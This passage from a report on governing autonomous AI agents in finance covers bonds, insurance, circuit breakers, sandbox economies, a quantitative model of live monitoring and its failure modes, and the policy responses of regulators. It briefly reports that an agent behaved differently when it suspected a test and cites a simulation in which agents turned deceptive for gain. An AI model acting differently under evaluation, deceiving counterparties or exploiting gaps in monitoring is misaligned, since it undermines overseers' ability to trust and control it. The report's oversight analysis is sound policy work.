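Human approval can catch errors that a cap allows, but people are slow. Someone who spends a minute on each payment can review 480 in an eight-hour day, while an agent might make thousands. The usual compromise is to review only large payments. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that reviewers may stop using their own judgement and simply approve whatever the AI suggests. An owner could test for this by occasionally adding false invoices and counting how many the reviewers catch.

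A bond is money that an owner deposits in advance to compensate anyone the agent harms. It is most useful when the owner is anonymous or broke, because the victim can be paid from the deposit without finding the owner. The cost is hardest on small organisations. If capital costs 10% a year, a $10,000 bond costs $1,000 a year, which few of the AI-run shops so far could have afforded. A marketplace could require a bond for entry, but the bond should not consist of the network's own tokens. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found an average fall of 93% in token value, which would reduce a $10,000 bond in tokens to $700.

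Insurance spreads the cost of accidents and gives insurers a reason to inspect agents before covering them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents for $5,000 each and expects claims on 1% of them in a year, which would total $500,000. If a flaw in one model led to claims on 3,000 agents at once, the insurer would owe $15 million. Insurers would probably exclude such events or cap their payments, so insurance would cover ordinary accidents much better than network-wide ones.

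### Limiting what agents lose together

Using several foundation models is the most direct protection against a flaw in one of them. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. A network that runs entirely on one model then has a 1% chance of failing completely. If the network is split equally between four models with independent faults, the chance that some part fails rises to about 4%, but the chance that half or more fails drops to about 0.06%.

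Nagaraj and Lee's main policy recommendation is to reduce dependence on any single foundation model before trouble starts. They also argue that owners left to themselves will invest too little in prevention, since part of the benefit goes to everyone else in the network. An owner who switches to the second-best model bears the whole cost of switching. A regulator could require model diversity among licensed firms, and a fund could require it among the organisations it backs, but nobody has the authority to impose it on an open network.

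Circuit breakers are automatic halts in trading or payments. US stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They paused four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to find out whether a price has fallen because of news or a software fault.

A badly set circuit breaker can make matters worse. China introduced one in January 2016 that closed its stock markets after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in four days, and the regulator then abandoned it. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. AI agents that knew the rule could do the same within seconds.

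Halting payments is riskier than halting trade, because a shop that can't pay its web host may go offline. A circuit breaker for payments would need to let small, regular bills through. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers could run breakers for their own customers. A smart contract can also have a pause function, but whoever holds its key can freeze everyone's money, which makes the key a target for theft.

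### A sandbox for the whole economy

Tomašev and colleagues propose designing the economy in which AI agents trade, rather than controlling the agents one by one. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. Such an economy may be planned or may arise spontaneously from many separate decisions, and it may be sealed off from the human economy or permeable to it.

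| | Sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A test market with pretend money, such as Vending-Bench Arena | A marketplace with its own currency and a controlled exchange for dollars |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade only with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that use ordinary money and serve ordinary customers |

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to join the existing economy by default. Their main worry about this is speed. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices, and a similar crash among agents could spread to the wider economy if nothing separated them from it.

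A sealed economy is safer because outsiders lose nothing if it crashes. It would also be useless, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The invoicing shop could not sell its program to human customers or pay for its server. A sealed economy would need a permanent subsidy, since agents cannot cover their running costs by trading with one another.

One proposal is to give agents their own currency, which would partly insulate the financial system outside the network. Suppose agents hold credits worth $50 million, and the official exchange lets them turn at most $1 million a day into dollars. If the agents lost confidence in the credits, they could not demand $50 million from banks and stablecoin issuers in one afternoon. But a fund that had promised its owners dollars on demand would still fail, and agents in a hurry would probably sell credits privately at a discount. A common currency also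 concentrates risk inside the network, as VIRTUAL does.

Such a barrier would require a law or an agreement among many owners, because each owner gains by letting an agent serve outside customers. Tomašev and colleagues think some higher-risk sectors may require agents to go through a sealed sandbox first. This seems the most practical version, since the seal is temporary and a regulator can make passing the test a condition of a licence. Britain already has something similar for self-driving vehicles, under a 2024 law that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* compares to a driving test. However, an agent may behave differently once it suspects a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending machine simulation.

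### What live monitoring can prevent

Chapter 4 of the monograph by Nagaraj and Lee is about controlling agents while they run. In their model, several monitors check an agent at regular intervals. At some unseen moment the agent may start to misbehave, perhaps because someone has tricked it, and its risk then drifts towards a limit. Monitoring works if

detection delay + reaction time < distance to the limit / speed of drift.

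On average, the detection delay is the interval between checks multiplied by

½ + ln(1/α)/D,

where α is the tolerance for false alarms and D measures how much each check reveals.

Suppose a fund's agent may hold at most $50,000 of any one token. It holds $40,000 when somebody tricks it into buying another $1,000 every hour, so it will reach the limit in ten hours. With hourly checks, α at 1% and D at 1, detection takes about 5.1 hours. If blocking the purchases takes another hour, the fund stays within its limit. With checks every two hours, detection and blocking take about 11.2 hours, and the fund exceeds its limit. If the checks were a day apart, even perfect ones would take 12 hours on average to detect the problem.

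The model has lessons for monitoring. Monitors should record what an agent tries to do as well as what it achieves, because a control that blocks bad orders also hides the evidence that something is wrong. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same price feed, since one false feed can mislead them all. Taking the median of the monitors' readings instead of the average protects against hijacked monitors, but it lengthens the main part of the detection delay by about 57%.

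The chapter's best-known result concerns actions that nobody can reverse, such as a final blockchain payment to a thief. In the model, these occur at random at a rate Λ, and the chance of at least one in a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

At a rate of 0.1% a day, the chance over a year is 31%, however many monitors the fund has. Removing some of the agent's authority to make payments does lower the rate, and halving it would reduce the chance over a year to 17%.

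### Does the result depend on its assumption?

Nagaraj and Lee assume that the irreversible action takes no time, and that nothing anyone does while the agent is running changes the rate at which such actions occur. Their conclusion that monitoring can't change the probability of such an action depends almost entirely on this assumption, because the probability can't change if the rate doesn't. They state the assumption openly and defend it by pointing out that a halt helps only if it comes before the payment, while the controller learns of the payment only when it happens.

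That is convincing for a fraud that needs only one ordinary-looking request, but less so when there are warning signs. Suppose a tricked agent makes its big payment at a random time, three hours later on average. If the controller notices the trick and switches the agent off after one hour, the agent can no longer pay, so the payment goes through in 28% of cases instead of all of them. The assumption excludes this possibility.

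Nagaraj and Lee add that monitoring can help when an irreversible action takes time, such as a payment that becomes final only after a delay. It helps more as the delay grows beyond the time needed to detect the problem and react. They classify the delay as prevention because somebody has to build it in beforehand. But a 24-hour hold on large payments protects nobody unless someone checks the payments during the hold, so prevention and monitoring are less separate than the result makes them seem.

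The advice for irreversible actions still holds despite these objections. It is to remove the powers an agent doesn't need, delay the use of those it does, and monitor during the delay. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms already block oversized orders before they reach the market instead of looking for them afterwards. In 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm about $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight lacked adequate controls to block such orders.

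### Separation of powers or a supervisor?

Another approach is to divide authority among agents so that none can approve its own work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes three branches modelled on a constitution. When the invoicing shop buys a software test, for example, the legislation branch writes the terms and limits into smart contracts. The execution branch does the work inside sealed hardware. The adjudication branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible action, and sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO". Agents that break the rules lose money they deposited as a stake.

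Finance adopted the same principle long ago, often after disasters. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because a trader in Singapore also ran the office that recorded his trades, which let him hide losses of more than £800 million. Ruan's design would also delay payments, leaving time for monitoring to catch a bad one.

Separate roles do not guarantee independent judgement, though. If all three branches ran on one model, they might share its blind spots, as the shopkeeper and the chief executive did in Project Vend.

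Ruan's rules would bind only agents that joined the system, whereas a financial supervisor can act against anyone who carries on a regulated activity. Ruan argues that careful agents normally lose business to careless ones because safety costs money, and that building safety into the platform removes this disadvantage. That would hold only among members, and careless agents could trade elsewhere. Token holders would also have power over the judges, so someone with enough money might be able to buy a verdict. Ruan acknowledges that more work is needed on when participants would accept such decisions as legitimate.

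The weakness of supervision is its timing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes the usual cycle, in which a firm identifies its risks, adds safeguards, monitors for failures and then improves the safeguards. This cycle depends on foreseeing what could go wrong. An agent's owner may not foresee much, because the agent chooses its own methods and may recruit other agents, and a supervisor who reviews the firm afterwards will find out too late. The paper therefore argues for regulation that acts during the process instead of reacting to failures.

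The evidence for Ruan's system is thin, consisting of a case study on paper about cross-border payments. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, whose network and token the design uses. Ruan cites a simulation in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during a crisis and gained wealth much faster than honest ones. That result supports the case for enforcement, as do the penalties that reduced market division in *Institutional AI*, but neither study tested Ruan's design. A sensible combination would be for a regulator to license platforms with built-in checks and hold their operators responsible for the judges, much as US regulators oversee stock exchanges that police their own members.

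### What authorities have done

Britain has been one of the most active countries on AI agents in finance. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait and see" approach and urged them to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year. Financial regulators would then oversee those companies directly.

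In April, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and promised to include AI in the Bank's existing exercises, but did not commit to a separate AI test. The Bank would also simulate trading by AI agents to learn when they might all trade in the same direction. The government was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and had designated none.

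The simulations appear to be Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements put AI agents in charge of portfolios in artificial markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the project and gives results from an October survey of financial firms:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms responding |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
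| Acting within set restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. It warned in November that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as its owner intended. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them. The report also calls the financing of the AI boom increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". That refers to large companies run by people, but it shows that supervisors already worry about circular funding.

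The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has moved from general statements towards specific expectations for AI agents. In October it planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026), and its guidance followed in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed and scale. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. At licensed firms, the duties stay with the business and its senior managers, according to *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026).

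This would catch a British company that sold an agent-run fund to the public. It would do much less about an anonymous fund in a smart contract, and nothing about the invoicing shop, which doesn't provide financial services. None of these measures appears to target funding links between agent-run organisations.

International bodies have mostly issued warnings and advice. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, called on financial institutions to build safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). It recommended 12 practices on matters such as testing and management oversight, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board issued a report on the dangers of advanced AI models to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking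 Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

The EU has acted faster than Britain on suppliers. In November 2025 its financial authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models. EU rules also require investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once, but most agent tokens fall outside those rules. The EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not trading or investing.

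The US has acted indirectly. The stablecoin law gives courts and police a way to freeze an agent's money, and in February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on voluntary standards for agents' identity and security. The federal government has also opposed many state AI rules, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

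### The case against early rules

Regulators could spend a lot of money on a problem that hardly exists yet. Only 2% of the British firms in the survey used agents with broad autonomy, and agent-run funds have been tiny by the standards of finance. Breeden defends rules that apply to any technology, partly because AI changes quickly. A detailed rule written for the agents of 2025 would already be out of date.

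Existing law also covers more than it may seem to. Fraud law, for example, still applies to an AI agent's owner. When the Bank of England and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely. But *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) points out that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate software that makes financial transactions with no human involved.

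Rules can also increase the risks they are meant to reduce. If compliance costs $50,000 a year, that is 0.05% of a $100 million fund but half of a $100,000 one. The surviving funds would be fewer and larger, and they might all buy the same approved software, which would make it more likely that a single problem hits all of them at once. Strict rules for agents with bank accounts could also lead other agents to use anonymous wallets, which would make them harder to stop.

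These are good arguments against detailed rules on how agents invest or which models they use, but weaker ones against measures that only keep later action possible, such as recording who owns an agent or making sure somebody can freeze its money. Those measures are fairly easy to introduce now and would be much harder to add once a million agents were trading without them. Limits on cross-holdings could wait until banks had lent a certain amount to agent-run organisations, but regulators would know when that had happened only if banks were already reporting those loans separately.
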